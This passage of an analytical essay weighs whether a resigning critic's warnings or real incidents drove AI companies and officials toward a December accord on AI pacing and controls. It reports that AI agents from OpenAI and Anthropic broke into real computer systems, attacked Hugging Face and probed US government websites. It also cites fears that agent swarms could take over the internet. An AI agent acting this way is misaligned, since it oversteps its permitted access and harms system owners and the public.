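AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken into real computer systems before Coxon said anything, so it is hard to say how much of what followed was due to the warnings.

Both companies had begun to react before he resigned. They paused some of their evaluations in the summer, so his September post can't have caused those pauses. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Amodei said he changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face, though an executive might not want to credit a critic who had just resigned.

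The break-in had been public since July, yet most of the people in Engagious's August groups had never heard of it. Singal calls Coxon's announcement the real tipping point in public discussion. Incidents alone had evidently not been enough. Neither had words alone, since several people had already left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety without setting off a similar discussion.

The warning and the incidents probably would not have had the same effect separately. People who wondered whether Coxon was exaggerating could find a recent example of AI out of control, and many would not have heard of it without him. Coxon said that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

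This is a judgement about a single sequence of events, and other things were changing too. AI had become more capable, there had been more incidents, elections were approaching, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Between Trump's "hoax" remark and the accord, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, which may have worried the president more than any prediction about the end of the decade. The warnings of 2023 had led to political action, including the Bletchley summit, without such an incident, but they came when ChatGPT was new and politicians were looking for something to say about it.

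In December the companies promised controls to stop AI models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as they had that summer. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making AI more capable might be necessary, and Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, but the government adopted neither. The warnings seem to have drawn attention to AI, while the incidents seem to have had more influence on what officials and companies agreed to do.

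Amodei's own argument stayed close to the incidents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is alarming, but far less so than extinction. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he wants action for a fairly similar reason.

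Amodei also thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense. He argues that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time, because AI models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Even if he is right, governments that ignored the call lost time they could have used to train inspectors and decide what auditors should look for. In December 2026 the six companies were still arranging to hire their auditors.
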